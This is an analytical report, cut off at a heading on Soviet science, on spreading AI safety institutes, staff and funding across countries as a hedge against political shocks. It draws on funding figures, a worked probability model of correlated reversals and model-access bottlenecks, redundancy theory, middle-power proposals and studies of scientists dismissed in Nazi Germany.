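# Geographic diversification of AI safety institutions as a hedge against political shocks

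## AI safety capacity and the countries that hold it

AI safety is the field of research and policy aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether from misuse or from behavior their developers did not intend. Most of the field's best-known institutions are in the United States and the United Kingdom. Geographic diversification means building up institutions, staff and funding in other countries too, so that a policy change in one country does not stop the work everywhere. The idea comes from investing, where holding many different assets reduces the loss when one fails.

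Whether geographic diversification works as a hedge for AI safety depends on what a government can take away. Safety capacity means the people, money, legal mandate, computing power and model access that let an institution study and reduce risks from advanced AI. A political shock is a sudden government decision that removes or redirects some of that capacity.

### The five parts of safety capacity

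The parts of AI safety capacity can exist separately in practice, as two government bodies show. The British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart (the US centre) opened as the US AI Safety Institute and has since changed its name twice.

Staff are probably the easiest part of an institute's capacity to lose. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of New York Times reporting, says that salaries below senior leadership at UK AISI reach at most £145,000, and that many of the staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there. Someone who took that pay cut can move to a company within a week if the job stops seeming worthwhile, so an institute can lose its staff even if its budget isn't cut.

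The Star reports £360 million (about $480 million) of government backing for UK AISI and about $10 million for the US centre for the year, but the two figures cover different periods. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the American annual budget at about one-eighth of the British one. That implies a British budget of roughly $80 million a year, so the £360 million must cover several years. In October 2026 the British government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

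An institution's mandate is its legal authority and assigned task. In mid-2026, the US centre's mandate was not set by statute. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) describes a bill to establish the centre in law, which was still at the committee stage that June. Without a statute, the executive branch can change the centre's task on its own, with no vote in Congress.

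Computing power matters because a tester with too little of it will underestimate what a model can do. UK AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) for each attempt at its long hacking tests, and has found that performance keeps rising up to that limit. A poorer institute that could afford only a tenth as many tokens would rate the same model as less dangerous.

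An institute's capacity also depends on its access to frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Each model's developer decides who may examine it and who gets pre-release access, which is permission to test it before launch. An institute cannot buy this access. A fully staffed institute without it can still do useful research on older or public models, but it cannot tell its government what the next frontier model will do.

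### What a safety institute does

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was the world's first, and grew out of a government taskforce that started work in April 2023, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026). It now has over 100 technical staff, and its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

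On 7 April 2026, the San Francisco AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. UK AISI got access to the model, evaluated it, and published its findings six days after the announcement.

The testers began with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a target system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025; Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Each challenge tests only one skill, so the institute had also built a simulated company network, "The Last Ones", to test whether a model can chain together dozens of steps, as a real attack requires. Going from first reconnaissance to full control of the network takes 32 steps, and the institute estimates that a human expert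 would need about 20 hours.

Mythos Preview completed the entire simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* therefore concludes only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access, and leaves open whether it could beat a well-defended one.

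That finding was soon out of date. When the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of the same model, it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. With so few runs, the difference could be luck, but the newer version also completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. By December the institute had built a harder network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. The testers ran both models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer cannot do. An institute that lost this kind of access in April would have had a badly outdated picture of what models could do by winter, however good its staff.

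Safety institutes like the UK's have no power to compel anyone. UK AISI cannot block a launch or fine a developer, and its researchers do not learn how companies train their top models. As a regulator, the European Union's AI Office can do more. Its inspection powers and schedule of fines have been in force since 2 August 2026, according to the personal site veda.ng.

A company's own safety team can watch a model during training and change it, which no safety institute can, but it works for the firm that wants to sell the product. Independent non-profit evaluators, such as METR in Berkeley and Apollo Research, which started in London, are not part of such a firm, but they have no public mandate and no formal place inside government. UK AISI, by contrast, works directly with Britain's national security agencies. The evaluators depend on donors and clients for money, and on the companies' goodwill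 for access to models.

### Where the capacity is

AI companies hold the models and most of the computing power. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its owner is in California. Most of the prominent safety non-profits are in or near San Francisco. There is a second cluster in London and Oxford, and there are smaller groups in cities such as Montreal, Paris and Beijing.

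Private funding is also mostly American. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until recently as Open Philanthropy. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving says it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving's public grants database shows less because it omits some large grants. FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, secured over $30 million in commitments the same year. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving first among the principal supporters, followed by two other funders based in the United States.

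Coefficient Giving's 2025 commitments are about 35 times the yearly budget of the US centre and more than four times that of UK AISI. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States does. America's weight in the field comes from its companies and donors, and very little from its safety institute. If Washington closed the US centre, the direct loss of money would be small, but the loss of its mandate, and of whatever access came with it, could be much larger.

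In the spring of 2026, fewer countries had access to Mythos than had funding. The Star lists Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore as countries with institutes similar to the British one, but UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. Counting institutes therefore makes the field look more spread out than counting the governments that could examine Mythos in April.

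Researcher counts are a poor guide to which countries hold AI safety capacity. About 1,100 people worked full time at dedicated AI safety organisations in 2025, roughly 600 of them on technical research, but these counts are broken down by organisation, not country. They also miss many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without the label. For AI as a whole, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the United States has more talent than any other country, though far fewer researchers move there now than in 2017. Safety researchers may not be distributed the same way.

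The best country-level figures count articles instead of people. They come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which counts an article for a country if at least one author works at an organisation there. Top-cited articles are the most-cited 10% of each year's articles.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Share of all safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of top-cited articles |
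|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 2% | 177% | 4% |

There are good reasons for caution about these figures, which suggest a fairly dispersed field in which Germany matters slightly more than Britain. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine-learning model selects the articles using a very broad definition of safety, and that it sometimes selects the wrong ones. The data exclude articles published only in Chinese and all non-public research. Some articles don't list where their authors work, which may be part of why the top ten countries together account for less than 60% of the total.

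The definition is broad enough that Robert Bosch, the German maker of car parts and appliances, is among ETO's top ten companies for safety articles. OpenAI and Anthropic are missing from the list, presumably because they publish so much of their safety work on their own websites.

ETO's counts are also inconsistent between updates. In the earlier update, American organisations accounted for 30% of about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 13,500. The newer update replaces 2018 with 2024, a much busier year, but includes fewer than 12,000 American articles. American researchers did not publish less, so the classifier or the data on authors must have changed. The table is decent evidence that many countries have people who could do safety research, but poor evidence of where the people who now test frontier models live.

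### The Network

Governments had begun to link their institutes before any of the main shocks in this history. On 21 November 2024, in San Francisco, ten founding members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (the Network, renamed in December 2025). They were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India were not among them. The launch followed a statement of intent from a summit in Seoul that May.

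The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes a forum for technical cooperation in four areas. Members would advance research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and share relevant results. They would work toward common practices for testing, perhaps with joint exercises, and common ways of interpreting the tests. They would also share information and tools with countries at every level of development.

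Each of the four commitments is qualified by "as appropriate" or "where appropriate". The statement creates no common budget or staff, gives members no right to examine models that other members can access, and makes no provision for a member that leaves or stops participating. These omissions are understandable, since the founders wanted to coordinate science rather than protect against the loss of a member. But the Network is the closest thing to an existing hedge, and on paper its members share knowledge while each government keeps its own capacity.

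### Withdrawal and gatekeeping

One kind of political shock is withdrawal, in which a government stops supporting safety work. A partial example came in 2025, when proposed budget cuts and the departure of key staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the US centre, raised doubts about its capacity, as CIO Dive reported.

In a gatekeeping shock, a government keeps the models or the results but restricts who may use them. In June 2026, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials to ask about reports that the US centre had been ordered to stop publishing its findings from testing frontier models (Senator Budd's office, 2026). ABC News reported that publication had stopped by November.

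Diversification protects better against a withdrawal than against a gatekeeping shock. After a withdrawal, another country can in principle hire the researchers and fund the work, and the main obstacles are time, cost and immigration rules. After a gatekeeping shock, institutes may lack a particular model or set of results that nobody abroad can reproduce at any price. Having ten well-funded institutes instead of one helps little if they all need the same American model.

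Counting institutes or countries is a poor way to judge how well AI safety work would withstand a political shock. That depends on whether, if one government turns against it, other countries still have enough safety capacity and the people there can still do the work.

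## When spreading across countries lowers risk, with a worked model

Investors can calculate how much protection they get from holding many assets, and the same calculation works for safety capacity spread across many countries. The amount of protection depends more on how often the countries' governments change policy together than on the number of countries.

### The variance formula

Suppose n countries hold equal shares of the world's safety capacity, and political shocks determine what fraction of its share each country keeps. Let s² be the variance of that fraction (a measure of how much it varies around its average) and r the correlation between the fractions kept by any two countries. If r is 0, a reversal in one country doesn't help predict a reversal in the other, while if r is 1, the two always reverse together.

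The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances in it. Here there are n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs². Each country holds only 1/n of the total, which divides the whole sum by n²:

variance of the average = (ns² + n(n − 1)rs²) / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

Spreading across five countries cuts the variance to a fifth if the correlation between countries, r, is 0, but doesn't cut it at all if r is 1. For values in between, the variance never falls below rs², where s² is the variance for a single country, however many countries join.

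A set of m fully independent countries would have a variance of s²/m. Setting this equal to the formula above gives m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r). This is the effective number of jurisdictions, meaning the number of fully independent countries that would give the same protection, measured by variance, as the n correlated ones. At a correlation of 0.5, five countries are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred countries to just under 2.

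### When lower variance is worth something

When political risk is the same in every country, spreading capacity does not change how much of it is expected to survive. If each country has a 20% chance of losing its share, the expected surviving capacity is 80% of the total, whether it is in one country or fifty. So if doubling capacity always doubled the benefit, a funder who wanted the greatest expected benefit should ignore political risk and put the money wherever it buys the most research.

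That changes if safety work needs some minimum capacity. Testing frontier models probably does, because it takes so much computing power. Below the minimum, the remaining staff and money are worth much less than their share of the total, so it makes sense to give up some of the best outcomes to avoid the worst ones.

Diminishing returns also favor spreading, but less strongly. Suppose value grows with the square root of capacity, so that quadrupling capacity only doubles the value. With a 20% chance of reversal in each country, the expected value is 0.80 of the maximum if all capacity is in one country and 0.89 if it is split evenly across five countries with independent risks.

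Spreading also helps if a surviving group can rebuild the field. A team that still has its testing software and experienced staff can train newcomers, while a government that starts from nothing has to relearn much of what that team knows. Even a small surviving team is therefore valuable, provided somebody will pay for the rebuilding.

Spreading protects work that can continue with a small part of its capacity, but it endangers work that needs nearly all of it. If the work needs 80% of total capacity, and that capacity is split evenly across five countries, at least four of them must avoid a shock. When each country has an independent 20% risk, the probability of that is only 0.74, compared with 0.80 if all the capacity were in one country.

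### Five countries and a common-cause shock

The inputs to the following example are illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance that a given government will turn against AI safety work, or the smallest capacity that would still be useful. The example rests on these assumptions:

- The world has one unit of safety capacity, and useful work needs at least 0.4 of it.
- Each country has a 20% chance of reversal over some period, such as one term of government. A reversal removes all the capacity in that country.
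- Capacity adds up across borders, so two institutes with 0.2 each can do what one institute with 0.4 can do.
- Nobody moves or rebuilds capacity during the period.
- To begin with, dispersal costs nothing and every country can get the models it needs.

If one country holds everything, the world meets the threshold with probability 0.80.

If five countries hold 0.2 each, any two of them are enough, and the work fails only if four or five reverse. With independent shocks, the chance that all five reverse is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, and the chance that exactly four do is 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 = 0.0064. The threshold is therefore met with probability 0.993, and the risk of failure drops from one in five to about one in 150. Spacecraft engineers use the same sum, which University of Maryland course notes give as the probability that k out of n units work.

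That result depends mostly on the assumption that reversals in different countries are independent. A common-cause shock is one event that damages capacity in several countries at once, and here it has a 10% chance of hitting all five. To keep each country's total risk at 20%, the chance of a separate, purely national reversal must be one in nine, because 1 − 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.2. The chance of meeting the threshold is then 0.9 × (1 − 5 × (1/9)⁴ × 8/9 − (1/9)⁵), or about 0.90.

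With the same figures, two given countries both reverse with probability 0.10 + 0.9 × (1/9)² = 0.111. If they were independent, that probability would be 0.04. Dividing the difference of 0.071 by the variance for a single country, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, gives a correlation of about 0.44. The effective number is therefore 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.44), or about 1.8.

Even 1.8 overstates the protection. Two fully independent countries with half the capacity each would meet the threshold with probability 0.96, well above 0.90. Variance is a poor measure of this risk because a common-cause shock is rare but destroys all capacity.

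Adding countries beyond the second barely helps. Two countries with half the capacity each already reach a probability of 0.89, and no number of countries can raise it above 0.90 because the common-cause shock hits them all. One unusually steady country, with a 10% risk of reversal instead of 20%, would do as well as all five.

Dispersal probably also wastes some capacity. If it wastes 10%, each country has 0.18 and two survivors have 0.36 between them. That is too little, so the work needs three survivors, and the probability falls slightly, to 0.89. Any loss up to a third would have the same effect, since three survivors would still be enough.

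### What a bottleneck does to the result

A bottleneck is a resource from one country that work in the other countries can't continue without. For safety testing, the obvious bottleneck is access to American frontier models. The US government interrupted that access in 2026.

Suppose there is a 15% chance that the country where the models are made withholds them from all the others. Assume that this is independent of the other shocks, that it leaves the producing country's own institutes unharmed, and that a cut to safety work in the producing country doesn't by itself stop foreigners from using its models. If the producing country withholds the models, the other four still have staff and money but can't do the work, and the producer's own 0.2 is too little. The probability of meeting the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.76. (Including the 10% efficiency loss makes no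 difference after rounding.)

Concentrating everything in the producing country would have given 0.80, so spreading is worse under these assumptions. The break-even point is a withholding risk of about 11%, or 10% with the efficiency loss, so a fairly small disagreement about American policy can change the recommendation.

The table shows results for different inputs. The common-cause shock is 10% unless a row gives another figure, and concentration in the producing country gives 0.80 in every row.

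| Five countries, unless stated otherwise | Chance of meeting the threshold |
|---|---|
| No withholding and no efficiency loss | 0.90 |
| The work needs 0.8 of capacity instead of 0.4 | 0.81 |
| The common-cause shock makes up the whole 20% | 0.80 |
| Dispersal wastes more than half of capacity | 0.50 or less |
| 15% chance of withholding | 0.76 |
| 15% chance of withholding, but open-weight models let the other countries keep half their capacity | 0.89 |
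| 15% chance of withholding, with capacity split equally between the producer and one other country | 0.88 |

At this threshold, a common-cause shock can erase the gain from spreading, but only withholding or a very large efficiency loss can make spreading worse than staying in one country. The two-country split does well because the producing country keeps enough capacity to meet the threshold alone. Anyone worried about both kinds of shock should probably build a second full-sized centre abroad before a third or fourth, and should keep a working centre where the models are.

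The row on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, matches advice from two cyber security academics at the University of Surrey. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recommends that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries that produce frontier models, and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. It recommends storing the fallback's weights on local machines, because a government can shut down a download site or hosted service as easily as it can cut off access to an American model. The paper is about cyber defence, but a safety institute that lost access to its usual models would be in much the same position.

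Woodward and Rogoyski also point out two weaknesses in this fallback. If Washington starts to regulate which foreign open-weight models its allies may use, both options will depend on the same government. The weights are also useless without enough hardware. The Chinese company Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for its open-weight Kimi K3. A further problem for safety work is that an open-weight model is no substitute for pre-release access to an American one.

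The bottleneck may be temporary. American export controls on encryption collapsed in the 1990s because the knowledge spread anyway, and Woodward and Rogoyski accept that controls on AI models may fail in the same way. But they argue that these controls would fail slowly, and that months without access do real harm while capabilities are growing fast.

### Why governments may change course together

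The correlation of 0.44 came from an assumed common shock. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism* (Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, 2006) sets out the main explanations for why real governments' policies move together. It defines policy diffusion as a process in which earlier choices in other countries systematically influence a government's decisions. Its null hypothesis is that each government decides independently, which is also the assumption behind the 0.993 in the example.

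There is reason to doubt that political shocks hit countries independently. Between 1980 and 2000, the share of countries that were democracies rose from under 30% to almost 60%, and privatisation went from an eccentric British idea to a standard policy in rich and poor countries. Both followed the S-shaped curve typical of innovations, in which a few countries adopt hesitantly, many then follow quickly, and adoption levels off. A political turn against AI safety could plausibly spread the same way.

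In coercion, the bluntest of the four mechanisms that Simmons and colleagues describe, a powerful country uses threats, rewards or its control over information to change what weaker countries do. A draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI may be an attempt at this. Reuters reported the letter in August 2026, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) discusses it. According to the draft, signatories of Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains, may not also join "duplicative initiatives" that conflict with American expectations. Reuters could not establish whether the letter would be sent. If Washington enforced such a rule, it might treat a joint foreign hedge against American policy as one of the prohibited initiatives.

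Competition can spread looser rules without any threat, because when one government loosens its rules, others follow for fear of losing investment and exports. The political scientist Duane Swank found that after the United States changed its corporate taxes in 1986, other rich countries with similar, lightly coordinated market economies followed most closely. Competition with the United States had much less effect on policy in the more coordinated economies of northern Europe. If AI policy spreads the way tax policy did, which is far from certain, Britain is a worse hedge against an American reversal than its expertise would suggest, and Germany is a better one.

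Governments also learn from each other, though sometimes selectively. Chang Kil Lee and David Strang studied cuts to public-sector employment in rich countries during the 1980s and 1990s. They found that governments responded to evidence from abroad that such cuts helped the economy but largely ignored evidence that bigger public sectors helped it. A government that believes safety rules slow growth could read the results of other countries' deregulation just as selectively.

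In emulation, a government copies leading countries or its peers because a policy has become the accepted thing to do, with little evidence about whether it works. This may partly explain why so many countries opened safety institutes within two years of the British one. A government that opened an institute mainly to keep up with its peers can also easily close it once they lose interest.

Simmons and colleagues distinguish diffusion from a common outside shock, such as a change in world prices, to which many governments respond at once. Both raise the correlation, but diffusion takes months or years, which gives staff and donors time to move to countries that have not yet changed course. The worked example assumes that nobody moves, so it overstates the risk from diffusion but is about right for a sudden common shock. Theory alone can't show how far other democracies followed the American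 and British changes of 2025.

### The case for redundancy

The political scientist Martin Landau attacked the view, usual among public administration reformers, that having two agencies do the same job is wasteful in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. The article begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could make up for it with other parts of the aircraft.

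The argument borrows the mathematician John von Neumann's result that enough unreliable parts, suitably combined, can make a system more reliable than any of them. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (Acquisition Talk, 2022) quotes Landau as saying that "arithmetic increases in redundancy" are enough "to yield geometric increases in reliability". If each agency has a 20% risk of failing, independently of the others, the chance that all of them fail is 4% with two agencies and less than 1% with three.

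The same article by Acquisition Talk, a blog on American defence purchasing, contrasts this with a chain in which every step must work. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 37% of the time. Safety institutes in different countries are parallel parts, so adding more increases reliability. But if these institutes all need the same frontier model, having more of them does not reduce the risk of losing it.

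Landau's other argument doesn't depend on political shocks. An organisation with only the minimum number of parts cannot detect its own errors, according to a passage in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021). The American Defense Department paid over $400 million on average for a rocket launch until a second supplier, SpaceX, showed that a launch could cost under $100 million. Similarly, two institutes that test the same model separately can catch each other's mistakes, so the second is useful even when no government changes course.

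Later writers have been less optimistic. Scott Sagan, who studied the security of nuclear facilities, warns that extra components can cause a failure that disables all of them. In a passage that Farnam Street reproduces, he adds that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Five safety institutes with separate budgets are less independent than they look if they all run the same testing software on the same American cloud service.

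Duplication can also reduce the effort each institute makes. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, models agencies that choose their own level of effort, and finds that several agencies can be less effective than one because of collective action problems. A small institute that expects UK AISI to test every major model has little reason to build its own testing capacity, and its government would discover the gap only when UK AISI stopped testing.

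Whether overlap is wasteful depends on what it is for. *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy* (Blanken and Lepore, 2012) sorts military cases by whether the units are identical or different, and by whether the commander can use the output of all of them or only the best. American nuclear forces had bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, any one of which could have inflicted massive damage. An enemy who found a way to stop one would still have faced the other two. By contrast, the Air Force's Thor missile and the Army's Jupiter were nearly the same weapon, built because each service wanted its own. Five institutes that run identical tests on the same model are closer to Thor and Jupiter. They would be a better hedge if they used different methods and relied on different suppliers.

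### What dispersal costs

Specialists are often more productive near each other, because they exchange ideas and change jobs easily. Brookings' *The case for promoting the geographic and social diffusion of AI development* traces this argument for concentration to the economist Alfred Marshall, although it favours wider diffusion. Spreading specialists across countries loses some of these benefits every year, while the hedge helps only in a year with a shock.

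Splitting a budget across countries may also leave each institute too small to be useful. UK AISI's budget of roughly $80 million a year, split five ways, would leave $16 million each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that independent model testing and a supply of trained staff would cost one country tens of millions of dollars a year, so each share would be at or below the bottom of that range. Two half-equipped teams may be unable to run a test that one fully equipped team could, which undermines the worked example's assumption that capacity adds up across borders.

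More institutes also mean more work for companies. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* warns that if every government develops its own standards, developers could face overlapping and confusing test regimes. A company that has to prepare the same model for ten institutes may well give early access to only two or three, which would bring back the concentration the extra institutes were supposed to reduce.

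The loss from dispersal might be smaller than these arguments suggest, or even negative. A LessWrong post, *There should be more AI safety hubs*, argues that many mid-career professionals would join the field but can't move to San Francisco or London, and that concentration encourages groupthink. The post concedes that setting up a hub takes time that people could put to better use, and that drawing researchers away from existing centres could do net harm. Nearly all the new sites it suggests, such as Seattle, Denver and Atlanta, are in the United States. These might widen the pool of talent, but they would all be exposed to the same political shocks from Washington.

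### Proposals from the middle powers

Much of the writing on this kind of hedge concerns middle powers. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) adapts a definition by Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, under which middle powers are advanced economies other than the United States and China. Most of these writers want to protect their countries' access to AI, and few focus on safety research, but the obstacles are largely the same.

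The most ambitious proposals try to remove the bottleneck. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It argues that mid-sized economies could still build competitive frontier models if they pooled their computing power, talent and data. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes a similar view of Canada. He told The Logic that the country is "too small by itself to have an influence" and should develop safer AI with the EU and other allies.

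In a June 2026 interview with Tom Reed, *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht estimates that a joint frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion averages $125 billion a year, more than 1,500 times UK AISI's annual budget. He considers such a model the only true hedge, because every other strategy is a bet that American access will continue or that cheaper models will stay close to the frontier.

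He also thinks the project probably won't happen. It would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips and, at least at first, American coding agents, and the US government could block both. He suggests that the coalition could threaten to withhold Dutch chipmaking machines or South Korean memory chips in return, but that is a lot to ask of governments that also depend on the United States for their defence.

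Brookings more modestly proposes that countries share the expensive parts, including major training runs, computing infrastructure and testing, while each keeps control of its own applications. It criticizes current efforts as scattered and too small. National projects in the low billions compete with more than $700 billion in capital spending by five American companies in 2026. Even Japan's Noetra project, one of the stronger examples, plans to run on only about 27,500 Nvidia chips.

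Satellite navigation is an encouraging precedent. The United States kept the ability to deny its GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. Woodward and Rogoyski use this case to argue that allies will pay for duplication when they can't fully trust a promise of access. But unlike a navigation system, a frontier model has to keep up with competitors that improve every few months.

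Some middle powers may prefer to stay close to Washington. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* lists alignment with a superpower as one of four strategies, alongside specialising in part of the supply chain, sharing sovereignty with other countries, and hedging by using AI from several countries. But Chatham House warns that alignment "is not a hedge", since it depends on the superpower remaining willing to provide access. In the worked example, alignment would still help if it brought a reliable promise that cut the withholding risk from 15% to 5%, which would raise the chance of meeting the threshold from 0.76 to 0.85.

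Researchers also disagree about whether AI safety groups should work in middle powers at all, and on what. Franklin (2026) argues that the rift between Europe and the United States gives European governments room to work with China on safety, perhaps by agreeing on procedures for AI incidents, and that a later American administration might then join. Franklin admits that this relies on "a heavy dose of hope". It also assumes that European policy has become independent of American policy, which is the crucial assumption for a hedge.

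In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that safety groups should stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers through middle powers. He says the movement has limited talent and money, and that attempts to regulate American companies from abroad have led people in Washington to see safety as a European import. He thinks these groups should instead help their own countries prepare for AI misuse and economic disruption.

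He criticizes advocacy and regulation more than research. An institute in Tokyo can study how to control AI systems, and publish the results, without any power over a company in California. But his point about national interest matters for the hedge, because a government short of money will probably cut an institute that serves humanity in general before one that protects the country's own hospitals and power grid. An institute with a clear national purpose may therefore have a lower risk of reversal.

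### Spreading by funder and by type of institution

Spreading across countries is only one way to divide the risk. If one large donor such as Coefficient Giving supports groups in Berkeley, London and Montreal, a change in its priorities will affect all three. Adding a group in a fourth country with the same donor wouldn't reduce that risk, but having several donors would, even if every group stayed in Berkeley.

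The type of institution matters especially for political shocks, because a government that cuts its safety institute doesn't automatically cut a privately funded non-profit in the same city. Suppose each has half the capacity in the worked example and an independent 20% risk of losing its funding. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.2², or 0.96, which is higher than the 0.90 for five countries exposed to a common-cause shock. Splitting capacity this way also requires no move abroad and sacrifices few agglomeration benefits.

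Real institutions are less independent than the model assumes. A government can affect a non-profit through visas, tax status or export rules, and a non-profit without a public mandate can't fully replace a government institute. Spreading work across types of institution therefore preserves research better than it preserves official advice to governments. If a government restricts access to AI models, companies' own safety teams are better placed than non-profits or government institutes because they already have the models, but they aren't independent testers.

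Combining these divisions makes sense. A government institute in London and a privately funded laboratory in Montreal are under different governments and have different funders, so a single decision is less likely to stop both than to stop two government institutes. But if both test the same American models, the risk that those models will be withheld is unchanged.

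## Historical studies of science displaced or cut off by politics

The worked example of five countries assumed that nobody moves or rebuilds capacity after a political shock. Several upheavals of the past century show how realistic that assumption is. Each hit some departments or fields and spared others for reasons that had little to do with the quality of their work, so economists treat these upheavals as natural experiments and compare the affected scientists with similar scientists who were spared.

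### Germany after 1933

On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law that expelled Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which employed most university professors. The University of Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 mathematicians, while Munich and Hamburg lost none.

*Quality Matters* (Waldinger 2010) uses this unevenness to measure the damage to the students left behind. It covers all 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics from a German university between 1923 and 1938. The government dismissed 18% of mathematics professors, who accounted for 47% of the field's citation-weighted publications. When the average quality of a department's professors fell by one standard deviation, a student's chance of publishing the dissertation in a top journal fell by 13 percentage points. The chance of ever becoming a full professor fell by 10 points, a large drop given that only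 19% of the students did so.

Colleagues suffered much less than students. In *Peer effects in science*, Waldinger (2012) followed the physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. Those who kept their posts were no less productive after losing colleagues in their own department, even very eminent ones. However, the working-paper version (2009) finds that losing a co-author of average quality cut a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

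*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the effects of the dismissals on university departments with those of bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the loss persisted in the long run. Losing 10% of its buildings and equipment temporarily reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) attributes the lasting decline to the lower quality of later hires. If safety institutes work the same way, one that loses its best people may seem unaffected for a year or two, because the remaining staff carry on while recruitment and training get worse.

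Most of the dismissed academics left Germany. In *Persecution and Escape*, Becker, Lindenthal and colleagues (2023) compiled a census of the 1,370 academics of Jewish origin who lost their posts, including obscure ones. By January 1939, 74% had emigrated, and by January 1945, 81% had, compared with 31% and 51% of Germany's Jewish population as a whole.

Professional contacts abroad made escape more likely. The law at first exempted some groups, including veterans who had fought at the front in the First World War, so academics differed in how early their colleagues were dismissed and driven abroad. Becker and colleagues use these differences in timing to separate the effect of contacts from that of talent. Ten additional former colleagues among the early emigrants raised an academic's chance of leaving by 1939 by about 5 percentage points, and later emigrants tended to choose the same destinations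 as these colleagues. The mathematician Richard Courant, for example, secured a temporary position in Cambridge for his colleague Fritz John and later brought him to New York University. Previous work at a foreign university had a similar effect to ten additional contacts. Exchanging staff between safety institutes before a shock might therefore be an inexpensive way to help researchers move abroad after one.

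Moser and colleagues measure what the United States gained from émigré chemists. They identify 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 of whom the Nazis dismissed. Roughly nine in ten of those dismissed found professional work abroad, including 26 in the United States and 26 in Britain. They then compare 60 classes of American patents in which the émigrés were active with 106 in which only other German chemists were.

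After 1933, American inventors obtained an estimated 31% more patents in the émigrés' fields than they otherwise would have, not counting the émigrés' own patents. The émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, so a second estimate, of 71%, is based on the fields in which dismissed chemists had patented before 1933. Most of the gain came from new inventors entering these fields, while established inventors became no more productive.

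Many of the estimated yearly effects become statistically insignificant when each patent class is allowed its own earlier trend. American patenting in the émigrés' fields also started from a lower level, about 149 patents per class each year compared with 218 in other fields, so some of the increase may be catch-up growth. The study also measures the American gain without subtracting the German loss, whereas a hedge depends on the world total.

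Discouragingly for AI safety, the effect on American patents did not peak until the 1950s and early 1960s, about 20 years after the chemists lost their jobs.

### The collapse of Soviet science

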